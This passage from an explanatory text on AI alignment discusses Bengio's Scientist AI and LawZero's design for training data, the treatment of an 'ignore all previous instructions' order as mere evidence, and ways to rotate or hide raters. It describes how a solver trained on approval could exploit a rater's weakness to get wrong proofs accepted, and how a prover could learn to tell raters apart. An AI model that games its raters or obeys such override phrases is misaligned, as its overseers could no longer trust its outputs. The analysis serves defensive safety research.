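Yoshua Bengio and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a system called Scientist AI, which would learn from what people say without automatically believing it or learning to imitate it. If the training data include the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system has observed only that someone wrote those words. It must infer whether the sentence is true, treating its truth as a hidden cause and allowing for the possibility that the writer was lying or mistaken. It would generate theories to explain its observations, then use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

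The earlier example of a rater who favours long proofs shows why such a system needs a model of people. This rater approves 90 per cent of correct proofs, 60 per cent of long wrong ones and 20 per cent of short wrong ones. If half of all proofs are correct, a short proof that the rater approves is correct with probability 0.82, but a long one only with probability 0.60. An honest predictor has to model the rater's weakness to get these probabilities right. A solver trained on the rater's approval would use the same weakness to get wrong proofs accepted.

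Bengio now helps lead LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing this design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how its training data should look. Measurements, the results of running programs and proved theorems would appear as facts. Nearly everything else would appear as a *communication act*, a record that a particular source made a statement at a particular time. The data would therefore record as fact that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward, but not that the claim is true. For every such claim, the system would have to consider the possibility that someone made it because it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* applies the same idea to users' attempts to take control of a system. An order to ignore all previous instructions would count only as evidence that someone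 had written those words.

Training would never reward an answer for its effects on the world, including its effects on readers. Developers also couldn't choose among saved versions by how well their predictions turned out after release. These rules would keep information about people from entering the system through ratings and limit how much enters through human choices, although people would still design the system and decide whether to use it.

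Much of this design exists only on paper. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting into facts and communication acts must achieve, but they have no finished algorithm for it. They also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they have not measured either.

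The problem Christiano described also remains. A system asked whether a claim is true must not instead report whether people would call it true, and in many subjects it has few measurements from which to learn the difference. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favor the true answer because a single fact can explain what many different people say. They treat this as an assumption that needs testing and concede that a network might have beliefs it can't put into words.

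Errors that everyone shares are the hardest case for this assumption. If every expert overlooks n = 0, they will all call a faulty proof complete, and the simplest explanation of their agreement is that the proof is complete. The system would need other evidence to discover the shared error, such as records of proofs that experts approved but Lean could not verify until someone added the missing case.

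Scientist AI would know enough about people to be useful for manipulating them. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use it to write propaganda aimed at particular voters. As a safeguard, the system would estimate how much harm an answer might do and withhold the answer if the risk was too high. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep knowledge about people out of the system, whereas Bengio and colleagues would allow it and try to ensure that the system had no goal that would lead it to manipulate anyone.

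The two approaches can also be combined. In the 2025 proposal, a general system of this kind could generate training data for narrow ones, in subjects chosen so that the narrow systems never become expert at persuasion or hacking. A prover trained this way would learn from a machine instead of from human writers. However, the machine would itself have learned from human writers, so the prover could still pick up some of their habits.

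### Rotating and separating raters

Developers who keep using human ratings can reduce what the system learns from them without redesigning it. For example, they can rotate the raters so that individual tastes partly cancel out, although tastes the raters share will remain.

For example, suppose all raters lean towards proofs with outlines by 0.2 in log-odds, which means choosing them about 55 per cent of the time. Each rater also has a personal leaning, in either direction, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging over 16 raters reduces the standard deviation of the personal leanings to 0.1 but does not change the shared 0.2. With the weak penalty used earlier (β = 0.1), the shared leaning alone would raise the share of proofs with outlines from a half to 88 per cent, however many raters took part.

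Rotating raters can also backfire, because a prover with several raters could benefit from telling them apart, whether by name or by the branch of mathematics each one marks. Developers should assign raters at random and hide their identities from the system. Random assignment also varies the rater, so an adversary or a probe can test whether the prover has learned who is marking.

Developers can also test the system with people who neither wrote its training data nor rated its outputs. This matters because Geva and colleagues found that accuracy often fell on questions from unfamiliar writers. If 30 per cent of mathematicians forget to check n = 0, one new checker has a 30 per cent chance of missing the gap, while three independent checkers have only a 2.7 per cent chance of all missing it. If the whole field forgets it, extra checkers from that field won't help. In a small specialism, developers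 may also struggle to find a qualified person whose work isn't in the training data.

A design can also have raters judge only results, which limits how much they reveal about their own reasoning. This works well for physics predictions that a measurement can confirm. It works less well when people decide whether a result is interesting or useful, because those judgements depend heavily on who makes them. It doesn't help with a prover that writes in prose, because the proof is the result, and raters can't judge it without judging the reasoning.
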